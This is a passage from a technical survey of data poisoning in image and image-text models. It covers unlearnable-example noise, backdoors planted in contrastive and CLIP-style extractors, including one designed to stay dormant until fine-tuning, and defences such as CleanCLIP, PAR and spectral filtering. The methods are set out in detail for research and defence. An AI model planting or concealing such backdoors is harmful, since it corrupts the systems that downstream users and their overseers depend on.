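| Autoregressive noise | 13.9% | 79.3% | 12.4% |
| SHR | 12.1% | 43.2% | 14.0% |

For autoregressive noise, freezing the first two blocks nearly restored normal accuracy, while freezing the last two gave no protection. Trainable early blocks can apparently learn to turn the noise into signals that the frozen later blocks respond to. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they froze one block at a time. Freezing either of the first two made several kinds of noise less effective, and freezing either of the last two made noise more effective.

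These results show that no single score fully measures feature quality. The clean accuracy of a head doesn't show which layers produced the features or whether training can still change them. In the table, freezing the last two blocks gives the higher clean accuracy but leaves the network with almost no protection against three of the five kinds of noise.

To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues measured how much of the noise gets through each layer. If Φ(x) is a layer's output for image x, the *perturbation transfer rate* is

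$$\mathrm{PTR}=\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|}{\|\Phi(x)\|}.$$

This rate grew from layer to layer in a network trained from scratch on altered images, but stayed low throughout a pretrained network with frozen early layers. The early layers' outputs for clean and altered versions of the same image had a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

Wang and colleagues argue that the early layers filter out noise that doesn't resemble natural images. Most of the energy in a photo is in low spatial frequencies, meaning smooth changes across large areas. The noise has relatively more energy in fine detail. For a small δ, the change in a layer's output is approximately

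$$\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\;\approx\;\nabla_x\Phi(x)\,\delta,$$

which is small when δ lies mostly in directions to which the layer barely responds. A layer that learned from photos responds mainly to patterns common in photos, so little of the noise reaches the layers that are still training.

They tested this idea by strengthening the supposed filter. During pretraining, they attached small classifiers to the early layers, which trains those layers to keep information about the object and discard the rest. As they increased the weight on this extra objective from 1 to 7, the accuracy of a network later trained on altered images rose from 66.5% to 80.6% with error-minimising noise and from 63.9% to 73.1% with autoregressive noise. This supports the explanation, although the extra classifiers may also have improved the early features in other ways.

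The filter doesn't stop all small changes, since the dog-and-fish attack succeeded against a frozen InceptionV3 with changes computed on that network's own weights. Lu and colleagues also computed their noise through the same frozen extractor that the victim used, so filtering can't fully explain why their heads did so well. A likely reason is that the noise moves each photo further into its own class's region of feature space, so a boundary that separates the altered photos may still be roughly right for clean ones. When the extractor can change, it can instead learn new features based on the noise.

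### Noise designed for pretrained networks

Computing the noise on a pretrained network did little to strengthen it when Li and colleagues tried this against a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights. Accuracy with error-minimising noise fell only from 61.8% to 59.8%, and with transferable unlearnable examples it hardly changed. A pretrained network can soon classify the photos correctly without help, so noise that only has to support the correct answer may not need to become very strong.

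Their own method, *BAIT*, makes the noise compete with the object. It gives each class j a noise pattern δ_j. In each round, a copy of the pretrained network takes one training step on normal pairs, such as frog photos with frog noise and the label "frog". BAIT then adds the noise of class j to a photo from a different class i, and adjusts the noise to lower

$$\ell\big(x_i+\delta_j,\;j;\;\theta\big).$$

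For example, noise for the ship class has to make the network classify a frog as a ship. The wrong class is at first the one the network most easily confuses with the true class, then a random one, and finally the least similar one. In the finished data set, each photo has its correct label and the noise for its own class. But the noise is now strong enough to override the object, so the network learns to rely on the noise.

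BAIT cut the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 14.4%, where guessing gives 10%. Using only the first kind of wrong class left accuracy at 23.7%. The noise also worked with weights it had not been computed on, lowering accuracy to 20.6% with CIFAR-100 weights and 9.8% with SVHN weights. When Li and colleagues computed noise on CIFAR-10 and applied it to 100 ImageNet classes, a network pretrained on 100 different ImageNet classes reached 24.2% accuracy. The other methods in that test left accuracy between 38% and 59%.

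JPEG compression removed much of the BAIT noise only at a very low image quality, where accuracy recovered to 68.1% but the pictures had obvious defects. Cropping out or blending parts of images helped little. *Orthogonal projection* may be a more serious threat to BAIT, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues developed it in 2023 against class-wise noise, the kind BAIT uses. It trains a linear classifier on the altered images, which mostly picks up the noise, and then removes from every image the directions that the classifier uses. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so this removes at most 10 directions out of 3,072. Li and colleagues did not test BAIT against this defence.

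Wang and colleagues designed their counter-attack for victims who freeze the early layers. Noise computed using the victim's exact ImageNet weights held accuracy to about 28%. With different pretrained weights, even another set trained on ImageNet, accuracy rose to 45% or more. The noise was fitted to one set of weights, and someone posting photos doesn't know which weights a stranger will use.

*Shallow Semantic Camouflage* aims for noise that any early layers trained on photos would let through. It computes the noise on a network whose early layers must behave like those of a pretrained reference network. The training loss has an extra term,

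$$\lambda\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Gram}\big(g(x+\delta)\big)-\mathrm{Gram}\big(g_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)\big\|^2,$$

where g and g_ref are the early layers of the two networks. The *Gram matrix* records which of a layer's filters tend to respond strongly together, a rough description of texture. The term is small when the first network's response to altered images has the same texture as the reference network's response to clean ones. Noise that lowers the classification loss on such a network has to act through signals that look natural to the early layers.

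The table shows how it did against ResNet-18 victims with frozen early layers, all trained on altered CIFAR-10 images.

| Victim's pretrained weights | Error-minimising noise | Shallow Semantic Camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.7% | 38.3% |
| CIFAR-100, with the strengthened filter | 72.0% | 47.2% |

Noise fitted to more than one set of weights carries over to new weights much better than noise fitted to a single set. It also limited three other convolutional architectures to between 28% and 42% accuracy. But a classifier with 47% accuracy has clearly learned something about the objects, and with the strongest filter its accuracy reached 55.3%.

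Accuracies are lower with BAIT, but its main tests let the victim's whole network train, which makes it easier for the noise to prevent learning. Neither study compared the two methods directly or tested them on a head trained on a completely frozen extractor. Lu and colleagues found that this set-up was the most resistant to ordinary error-minimising noise.

### Recovering features without clean pretraining

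A network can also learn useful features when all its training images are altered. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on unlearnable data, froze their extractors and fitted new heads with 5,000 clean images. A new head reached 70.0% accuracy on the best extractor trained with error-maximising noise and 58.7% on the best one trained with autoregressive noise, compared with 36.0% on a random, untrained extractor. As in the tests with wrong labels, the networks had learned useful features despite having poor original heads.

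Error-minimising noise did more lasting harm. The new head reached 39.6% after training on the sample-wise version and 34.1% after the class-wise version, about the same as with random features. A new head is therefore not enough to counter this noise, and engineers need to change how the extractor learns.

One way to learn from these images is adversarial training, because the changes it makes to them disrupt the noise. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) counters this with noise that keeps the loss low even under such changes. Another way is contrastive learning, which ignores labels, so the network is less likely to learn a pattern shared by all images of one class, such as frogs. The network still learns some of the noise.

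*VESPR*, which Styborski, Lyu and colleagues introduced in *Exploiting Supervised Poison Vulnerability to Strengthen Self-Supervised Defense* (2024), trains one extractor on contrastive learning and label prediction at once. Contrastive learning uses two copies of each image. Before each update, VESPR changes the pixel values in one copy by up to 4 steps out of 255, in the direction that most raises the label-prediction loss. The label predictor tends to rely on the noise, so the changes that raise its loss most are usually those that hide the noise. The extractor then has to rely more on the objects to meet the contrastive goal.

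The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes. The last two columns cover seven kinds of noise.

| Training method | Clean images | Error-minimising noise | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.7% | 6.3% | 21.4% | 6.1% |
| Adversarial | 69.8% | 43.3% | 44.3% | 28.9% |
| Contrastive | 71.0% | 50.0% | 46.1% | 14.8% |
| Contrastive and ordinary | 79.7% | 56.7% | 51.2% | 21.8% |
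| VESPR | 74.8% | 49.3% | 55.4% | 45.2% |

VESPR's advantage is that no kind of noise defeats it, though it isn't the best method against every kind. Just adding the contrastive goal to ordinary training did better against error-minimising noise. Styborski and colleagues used only a fifth of the images for three kinds of noise, including error-minimising noise, so part of the gap from clean accuracy probably comes from having less data.

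On CIFAR-10, VESPR averaged 86.7% and never fell below 80.3%. With error-minimising noise it reached 89.4%, the same as with clean images. It had no clean pretraining, so resistance to this noise can come from the training method as well as from features learned beforehand. Styborski and colleagues tested neither BAIT nor Shallow Semantic Camouflage, which came two years later.

### A loss for the people protected

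This resistance is welcome to an engineer whose data a saboteur has altered, but it means that the protection has failed for people who use such noise to guard their own photos. One of the easiest ways around that protection is to start from a downloaded network, which is also the most convenient way to train a classifier.

Newer noise like BAIT can protect only photos that people have not yet posted. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) points out that someone who has collected protected photos can keep them and train on them later with better methods, while the owners can't improve the noise in those copies. It concludes that people need legal protection from facial recognition, because technical protection won't last. The two 2026 studies did not test faces, but their results for older kinds of noise fit this argument. Noise that had kept networks trained from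 scratch close to chance accuracy often failed when the networks started from pretrained weights.

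## What if the feature extractor itself was trained on poisoned data?

A clean extractor can limit the damage when a head is trained on poisoned images, but an engineer who downloads an extractor usually can't check that it is clean. CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on images selected automatically from the web. DINOv2's 142 million images came from a pool of about 1.2 billion. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* warns that relying on so much unvetted data gives attackers several ways to attack. If the extractor was trained on poisoned images, a head trained only on clean images can still carry the attacker's backdoor.

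### How a head inherits a backdoor

Write x ⊕ t for an image x with the trigger t added. Suppose poisoned pretraining has taught an extractor to give every triggered image nearly the same features u, and u lies among the features of ordinary dogs. A head trained later then gives a triggered image the score

$$s_k(x\oplus t)=w_k^\top f(x\oplus t)+b_k\;\approx\;w_k^\top u+b_k ,$$

which hardly depends on x. A head that classifies dogs correctly will therefore usually classify a triggered panda as a dog too. The attacker doesn't need access to the head's training data, and one poisoned extractor can affect every classifier built on it.

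Contrastive pretraining on images uses no labels that an attacker could falsify. It pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same image and pushes apart the features of different images. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) calls the pull *alignment* and the push *uniformity*. Backdoor attacks exploit alignment by using images in which one copy is likely to show the trigger and the other an object from the attacker's chosen class, so training pulls the features of the two together.

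### A few hundred captioned images

The early evidence comes from CLIP-style models, which consist of an image network and a text network trained together so that an image and its caption get similar features. These models can classify images without a head, using *zero-shot classification*. The engineer writes a description of each class, like "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the class whose description has the features closest to the image's.

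In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained contrastive models on 3 million captioned images from the web. To plant a backdoor, they added a small checkerboard patch to a few hundred varied photos and gave them captions describing the target class. Training could in principle match these photos to their captions by changing the text features instead of the image features. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions for the class, which makes it easier for training to change the features of images with the patch.

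With 300 poisoned images, 0.01% of the data, the backdoor worked about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. At the time, clean-label attacks on ordinary classifiers typically needed to poison about 1% of the data. An attack on a single chosen image used only three poisoned copies of it, with captions for the wrong class, and succeeded 40% of the time in a 1,000-class task. None of the poisoned models had a statistically significant loss of zero-shot accuracy.

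Carlini and Terzis found that a zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable to a backdoor while a head trained on clean images, using the same poisoned extractor, was not. They did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the poison pulls triggered images towards the text features of the target class, while the head learns its boundaries from real photos of that class, whose features may be some way from the text features.

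### Noisy alignment

For extractors that learn from images alone, earlier attacks mostly pasted the trigger onto photos of the target class. This links the trigger to the class, but a photo of a panda with the trigger added still has panda features, which can outweigh the trigger.

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, poisoned the extractor's training data with composite images. One half of each image is a photo of the target class, and the other half is an unrelated photo with the trigger in its centre. Contrastive learning compares two random crops of the same image. When one crop falls in each half, the extractor learns to give the unrelated photo the features of the target class. Because the unrelated photo differs from one poisoned image to the next but the trigger stays the same, the extractor learns to rely on the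 trigger and ignore the rest of the photo.

Let u be the features of the target-class photo, scaled to length 1, and v the features of the triggered photo. Chen and colleagues split v into a part along u and a remainder, v = αu + v⊥. The similarity that training tries to raise is then

$$\cos(v,u)=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\|v_\perp\|^2}} .$$

Training can raise it by increasing α, which strengthens the link to the target class, or by shrinking v⊥, which holds what is left of the panda. The earlier attacks only increased α. Chen and colleagues also calculated that a useful pair of crops is most likely when two pictures of equal size are placed side by side with no gap.

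The attacker needs some photos of the target class and has to assume that the victim uses random cropping, but doesn't need to know the network or the contrastive method. The table gives results on 100 ImageNet classes with about 650 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the training data. Each result comes from a head trained on the frozen extractor. The success rate is the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the target class.

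| Contrastive method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 68.3% | 12.2% | 84.8% |
| BYOL | 79.2% | 10.8% | 71.4% |
| SimSiam | 66.5% | 2.6% | 97.1% |
| SimCLR | 70.1% | 21.1% | 64.8% |

Clean accuracy was comparable to that of unpoisoned extractors. On CIFAR-10 the success rate was 73–86%, but that test used about 2,500 poisoned images. Chen and colleagues also call this 0.5%, although it is 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

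The method also works on image-text models, where a caption takes the place of the target-class photo. With 250 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000, the attack's success rate was 100%. Starting from a clean pretrained model didn't prevent this when the extractor was fine-tuned on poisoned pairs. The success rate was 100% for a pretrained CLIP model and 99% for SigLIP, a similar model.

Some defences removed the backdoor but greatly reduced accuracy. In one test, turning off random cropping cut the attack's success rate from 82.3% to 0.9%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 66.1% to 36.1%. Requiring each crop to cover at least 80% of the image gave a success rate of 0.5% and an accuracy of 42.9%. *Distillation*, which trains a new network to imitate the suspect one on clean images only, brought the success rate below 1% but also significantly reduced accuracy. Methods for detecting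 the poisoned images did much worse on the ImageNet classes than on CIFAR-10.

### Why quality measures miss a backdoor

Clean accuracy depends on where the extractor maps ordinary images in feature space. A backdoor changes where it maps triggered images, so attack success can vary almost independently of clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained MoCo v2 extractors under six attacks, one of which let the attacker control the training pairs directly. Attack success rates ranged from 1.1% to 97.3%, but clean accuracy stayed between 67.6% and 68.4%, so an engineer could not have identified the dangerous extractors by comparing their clean accuracy.

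The separability ratios would also miss a backdoor, because they use only clean images. A rule that discards images with unusual features wouldn't help much either, because a successful backdoor gives triggered images features similar to those of ordinary images in the target class.

The training loss often reveals a backdoor in supervised training, but it may not when the feature extractor is trained contrastively. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found that the contrastive loss tends to fall at about the same rate on poisoned images as on clean ones, because the network has to learn both the trigger and the ordinary content of the poisoned images.

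Someone who knows the trigger can easily detect the backdoor. In Carlini and Terzis's models, the embeddings of two random images typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but adding the trigger patch to both images raised it to 0.78. An engineer who doesn't know the trigger doesn't know which images to compare.

### Poison that does lower measured quality

An indiscriminate attacker wants the extractor to produce bad features, so a successful attack lowers clean accuracy. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) first showed that noise designed for supervised training barely affects contrastive learning. SimCLR still reached 91.3% accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, compared with 91.8% when trained on clean images.

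Their own attack, *contrastive poisoning*, gives the network a shortcut to alignment instead of to the label. The attacker computes the noise with the same alternating method and pixel limit as error-minimising noise, but lowers the contrastive loss instead of the classification loss. The noise has to still work after the crops and colour changes of contrastive learning, so the attacker also computes gradients through those changes. An extractor trained on the altered images can match two copies of an image by their noise without learning what the image shows. On clean images, the copies' features are often far apart.

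When every pretraining image contained noise, a head trained on clean data reached only 44.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy also fell on other tasks that used the same extractor, from 47.2% to 16.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 78.2% to 43.1% on STL-10, another collection of small photos.

This attack needs far more poisoned data than a backdoor attack. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the share of altered images falls, compared with leaving those images out.

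| Share of images altered | Trained on all images | Trained only on the clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.9% | None left |
| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| 5% | 89.6% | 89.5% |

When at least half of the images carry the noise, training on them is worse than leaving them out. At 20% or less, the effect is little worse than losing those images. A drop from 91.8% to 88.1% could also be mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs, so even this kind of poison is obvious only in large amounts.

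He et al. also tested defences. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 44.9% to 79.3%, and randomly deleting pixels and filling them in from the rest of the image raised it to 85.6%.

### Larger models and longer pretraining

Larger models were easier to backdoor in Carlini and Terzis's tests. Their score measures how much adding the trigger to two images increases the similarity of their features, in standard deviations of the similarity between ordinary images. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. With 5 million, the score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3. With 30 million, it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. The larger models were also more accurate, so in these tests the models with better features were more vulnerable.

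Adding clean data didn't weaken the backdoor much either. With 300 poisoned images, it was about as strong in a data set of 3 million images as in one of 50,000. With only 75, it began to weaken once the data set passed a million. Although 75 images were evidently too few to rely on, the result resembles a later finding that backdooring a language model takes a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the data set.

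Size had a slightly different effect on contrastive poisoning. He and colleagues computed noise on a ResNet-18 and trained other networks on the altered images. ResNet-50 lost 43.7 points and ResNet-18 lost 46.9. The larger network did slightly better, possibly because the noise was made for ResNet-18.

Longer pretraining weakened some earlier backdoors. Chen and colleagues found that one, CorruptEncoder, reached 60–80% success within 50–100 epochs but often faded after that, falling to 20.4% with BYOL by the end of training. They suggest that uniformity gradually pushes triggered images away from the target class. Another attack, noisy alignment, still succeeded 65–97% of the time after 300 epochs, so an engineer can't rely on longer training to remove a backdoor.

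### Cleaning an inherited backdoor by fine-tuning

Engineers often fine-tune a downloaded extractor on their own clean data, which might erase a backdoor. *CleanCLIP* (2023) proposes a fine-tuning method meant to do this. It keeps CLIP's usual training on captioned images and also trains the extractor to give each image and a heavily distorted copy of it similar features. This second goal weakens the link between the trigger and the caption. In the paper's tests, the method greatly reduced the attack's success rate from about 99.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

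Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, found that the result depends heavily on the trigger. Random noise resembles the distortions that CleanCLIP applies, but stripes or text survive them. Their alternative, *PAR*, doesn't depend on guessing what the trigger looks like. It fine-tunes on

$$L_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac12\big(S_{\text{image}}+S_{\text{text}}\big),$$

where each S is the average squared distance between the model's current features and those of the poisoned model. Subtracting the distances pushes the model away from its poisoned state. Each term switches off once its distance passes a threshold, and the ordinary CLIP loss then restores accuracy.

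The table gives attack success in percent before and after fine-tuning on 250,000 clean captioned images.

| Trigger | ResNet-50: before | CleanCLIP | PAR | Vision transformer: before | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 99.2 | 14.5 | 6.3 | 89.9 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Patch of coloured stripes | 99.8 | 62.3 | 42.4 | 99.1 | 86.8 | 50.1 |
| Faint noise over the image | 99.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
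| Faint stripes over the image | 95.6 | 61.8 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Faint triangles | 85.7 | 48.7 | 10.3 | 99.7 | 91.4 | 15.9 |
| The word "Watermarked" | 95.6 | 42.4 | 18.1 | 99.8 | 62.9 | 37.3 |

Both methods lowered clean accuracy by about 4 or 5 points. The vision transformer was easier to clean than the ResNet-50 for some triggers and harder for others. PAR can remove more of the backdoor, but with a larger loss of clean accuracy. With 500,000 artificial captioned images, it cut the striped patch's success rate on the transformer to 3.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 59.8% to 48.0%. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) are also pessimistic about fine-tuning the whole model, especially when clean data is scarce, and in *Neural Antidote* they tune the text prompts instead.

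Better features may make a poisoned extractor harder to clean. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, trained models on 3 and 6 million captioned images with several training objectives. The objectives that gave higher zero-shot accuracy also tended to make backdoors harder to remove, and the removal method CleanCLIP failed on models trained with the stronger objectives, even after extensive tuning.

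This seems to conflict with Singh and colleagues' results, where CleanCLIP removed most of the noise-patch backdoor from models with 57–60% accuracy. The models in the original CleanCLIP tests had only about 19% accuracy. The timing of the poisoning may explain the difference. Singh and colleagues added the backdoor to OpenAI's finished CLIP models by training them for five more epochs on about 400,000 images, 2,000 of them poisoned. A backdoor added late may be easier to remove than one the network learned along with its features, but neither study tested this.

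### Backdoors that appear after fine-tuning

An attacker who publishes the extractor controls its whole training, so they can do more than one who only poisons web images. Older attacks of this kind often stopped working when the victim fine-tuned every layer, with one attack's success rate falling from 99% to 0%.

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that is inactive when the extractor is published and returns when the victim fine-tunes it on clean data. The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of a clean model on data like the victim's and computes a trigger that works on all of them. The attacker then trains the extractor on the ordinary task and the backdoor together, and finally trains it to stop responding to the trigger before publishing it. With a ResNet-50 and a set of aerial photos, the backdoor's success rate was 0.01% at release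 and 87% after fine-tuning.

In a harder test, the attacker and the victim used different collections of aerial photos. The success rates below exclude images that the classifier assigned to the target class even without the trigger.

| Extractor | Clean accuracy | Success of the new attack | Best earlier targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 87.5% | 17.9% |
| CLIP | 92.3% | 48.9% | 0.6% |
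| DINOv2 | 91.3% | 39.7% | 5.3% |

The two more accurate extractors were harder to backdoor, whereas Carlini and Terzis, and Verma and colleagues, found the opposite. Jin and colleagues suggest that CLIP's features move more during fine-tuning. But when they saved the poisoned ResNet-50 at different levels of clean accuracy, the attack succeeded more often after fine-tuning on the more accurate versions (a correlation of 0.54). Clean fine-tuning probably disturbs a backdoor less when the backdoor relies on features that the task also needs. For another attack the correlation was −0.46, so accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a backdoor survives.

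Removing the backdoor after fine-tuning was also difficult. Deleting neurons that are inactive on clean images cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 20%, but accuracy fell from about 93% to 62%. Further training on clean data restored the accuracy but also raised the success rate to 48%. CLIP-Inspector, a tool made specifically for CLIP, flagged all five backdoored CLIP models and reduced the success rate to 2.15%, with 95% clean accuracy.

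The attacker also has to predict the victim's task fairly closely. In one test, the attack succeeded 45% of the time when the victim fine-tuned the extractor on photos of house numbers. The success rate fell to 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned the same extractor on handwritten digits, even though both tasks use the same ten classes.

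## Can good features help find and remove poisoned examples?

Engineers can also use features to search a training set for poison before they train the final model. A *filter* scores each training example by its features and discards the most suspicious ones. This works only if the extractor's features separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Some filters use an extractor the engineer already trusts, while others train a network on the suspect data and examine the features it learns.

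### Distance from the class centre

The simplest filters assume that harmful examples lie far from the rest of their class. Let μ_y be the average feature vector of class y, and μ_{−y} that of the other class. Steinhardt and colleagues keep an example only if

$$\|f(x)-\mu_y\|\le r_y \quad\text{and}\quad \big|(f(x)-\mu_y)^\top(\mu_y-\mu_{-y})\big|\le s_y .$$

The first condition, the *sphere* filter, limits the distance from the class centre in any direction. The second, the *slab* filter, limits that distance only along the line between the two centres. The engineer sets r_y and s_y so that the filter discards a chosen share of the data.

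When there are many features, the sphere alone can let through extreme poisoned examples. Suppose 2,048 features vary independently, each with standard deviation σ. An ordinary photo then lies about 45σ from its class centre, because small differences in every feature add up. A sphere wide enough to keep that photo also admits a poisoned example 45σ away in a single direction, where ordinary photos rarely go beyond 3σ. Real features are correlated, so the actual difference is smaller. The slab removes examples that lie too far out in the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart.

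When both filters used the true class centres, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the error above 4% on MNIST 1–7 or Dogfish, even at a 30% budget. But an engineer has to estimate the centres from data that may be poisoned. The poison can then move the centres and turn the line between them, so that the slab admits examples it should reject. With estimated centres, the error at a 30% budget reached 40% on MNIST 1–7 and 22% on Dogfish. Attacks still had little effect on either data set at budgets up to 5%, so the weakness matters mainly when the attacker controls a large share of the data.

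Even an ideal filter, which uses the true class centres, doesn't help much if the features are poor. On IMDB, a set of reviews represented by which of 89,527 words they contain, poisoning with a 3% budget raised the error from 12% to 23% despite this filter. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which give the attacker more ways to get poisoned examples past the filter but don't help separate the classes.

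### Less room, but no better separation

Suya and colleagues applied the sphere and slab filters together to test whether filtering has the effects their theory predicts. Filtering shrinks the constraint set, so it should reduce the projected constraint size, which is the width of that set along the classifier's weight vector, but have little effect on how well the clean classes separate. The table compares each data set with and without filtering.

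| Data set and budget | Filter | Sep/Size | Sep/SD | Clean error | Error increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7, 10% | None | 0.23 | 6.25 | 1.2% | 7.7 |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% | Sphere and slab | 0.43 | 6.25 | 2.4% | 1.0 |
| Dogfish, 3% | None | 0.05 | 5.14 | 0.8% | 8.7 |
| Dogfish, 3% | Sphere and slab | 0.12 | 5.14 | 1.2% | 4.3 |
| Enron, 3% | None | 0.01 | 1.18 | 2.9% | 31.9 |
| Enron, 3% | Sphere and slab | 0.11 | 1.18 | 3.2% | 25.6 |

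On Dogfish, the attacker's region shrank from about 20 times the gap between the classes to about 8 times, and the damage roughly halved. The 8.7 figure is probably the final error rather than the increase, since the main results give a clean error of 0.8% and an increase of 7.9 points. Sep/SD stayed constant partly because Suya and colleagues computed it from clean test examples, which the filter doesn't change.

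With the filter, Enron and Dogfish have almost the same Sep/Size, but poisoning still does about six times as much damage on Enron, probably because Enron's Sep/SD is much lower. Filtering can remove the attacker's most extreme options, but the engineer still needs features that separate the classes. This is a good reason to combine a filter with a better feature extractor, although Suya and colleagues didn't test the two together.

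The filter also doubled the error on MNIST 1–7 when there was no attack. On that dataset, a classifier without any defence loses only 2.4 points of accuracy to poisoning at a 3% budget.

### Disagreement with the nearest neighbours

A poisoned image can have features close to those of ordinary images but a different label. In a feature collision, for example, a poisoned dog photo is labeled "dog" but has the features of a fish. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduced the *deep k-NN* filter. For each image, the filter finds the k training images with the closest features and discards the image if its label isn't the most common one among them.

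The number k has to be more than twice the number of poisoned images, or poisoned images can outnumber clean ones among an image's nearest neighbours. Suppose five poisoned ships surround a frog in feature space and k is 11. Each poisoned ship has at most four others among its 11 nearest neighbours, so at least seven are clean, and most of those should be frogs. The engineer doesn't know how many poisoned images there are, but a large k usually works. Peri and colleagues recommend one to two times the number of images in the largest class. Above four times that number, the filter discards so many clean images that accuracy drops sharply.

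The filter was tested on CIFAR-10, using only poison that had succeeded against an undefended network. The feature extractors had been trained on clean images. The table compares deep k-NN with a filter that discards the images farthest from their class centre.

| Attack | Filter | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
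| Feature collision | Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% | 74.6% |
| Feature collision | Class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% | 74.6% |
| Convex polytope | Deep k-NN | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Convex polytope | Class centre | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% | 93.4% |

The centre filter did much better against convex polytope attacks partly because it discarded about a tenth of the data in that test, compared with 1% in the other. Discarding a tenth of the images at random stopped a third of the convex polytope attacks, since each used only five poisoned images.

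The feature-collision test used a small AlexNet with under 75% accuracy, yet the filter missed only one poisoned image. For filtering, an extractor evidently only has to separate the two classes involved, so that an image labeled "dog" stands out among images of fish.

Deep k-NN relies on poisoned images lying near images with a different label in feature space. MetaPoison's images were not near their target there, so the filter may well miss them. The filter also stopped fewer attacks when the target's class had fewer than about 70% as many images as the others, because there were too few correctly labelled neighbours to outvote the poison. Copying the small class's images until all classes were equal in size restored nearly perfect results.

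### The main direction of variation

A backdoor's poisoned images all share a trigger, so they may form a group within the target class. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for this group in the features of a network trained on the poisoned data. For each class, they subtract the average feature vector f̄ and find the direction v along which the features vary most, known as the top singular direction. Each image gets the score

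$$\tau_i=\big((f(x_i)-\bar f)^\top v\big)^2 .$$

The filter discards the highest-scoring images. It removes 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned images the engineer expects. The engineer then trains a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

A distinct group of poisoned images stretches the class towards itself. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the two groups' averages are a distance Δ apart, the poison adds a variance of ε(1−ε)Δ² along the line between them. Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates nearly all of the poison from the clean images if

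$$\Delta^2\ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. When 5% of the class is poisoned, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. Smaller amounts of poison need a wider gap, and so do features that vary a lot within a class.

Raw pixels don't meet this condition in practice. When Tran and colleagues applied the method directly to CIFAR-10 images, it couldn't find the poison, because the trigger was often a single pixel, a tiny part of the difference between two bird photos. But in the poisoned data that pixel predicts the label "bird", so training favors features that amplify it. In one test, adding poisoned planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

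The results fit this explanation. Each row is a separate backdoor with 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 clean ones. The success rate is the share of triggered images that the network assigned to the target class.

| Target class | Success before filtering | Poisoned images missed | Success after retraining | Rate for a network never poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, first backdoor | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
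| Cat, first backdoor | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bird, second backdoor | 97.9% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cat, second backdoor | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The better the network had learned the backdoor, the fewer poisoned images the filter missed. Even the 57 missed images were too few to plant the backdoor again. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92.2% and 93.0%, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data. That is a good result given that the rule removes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean, if the engineer applies it to all ten classes.

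Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to increase the variation within it. The filter still found every poisoned car labelled as a pet.

This method finds poisoned examples using a network that has already learned the backdoor. A trusted pretrained extractor hasn't been trained to amplify an arbitrary pixel, so the filter might do worse with its features, even if they separate birds from cats well.

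### Where the spectral filter fails

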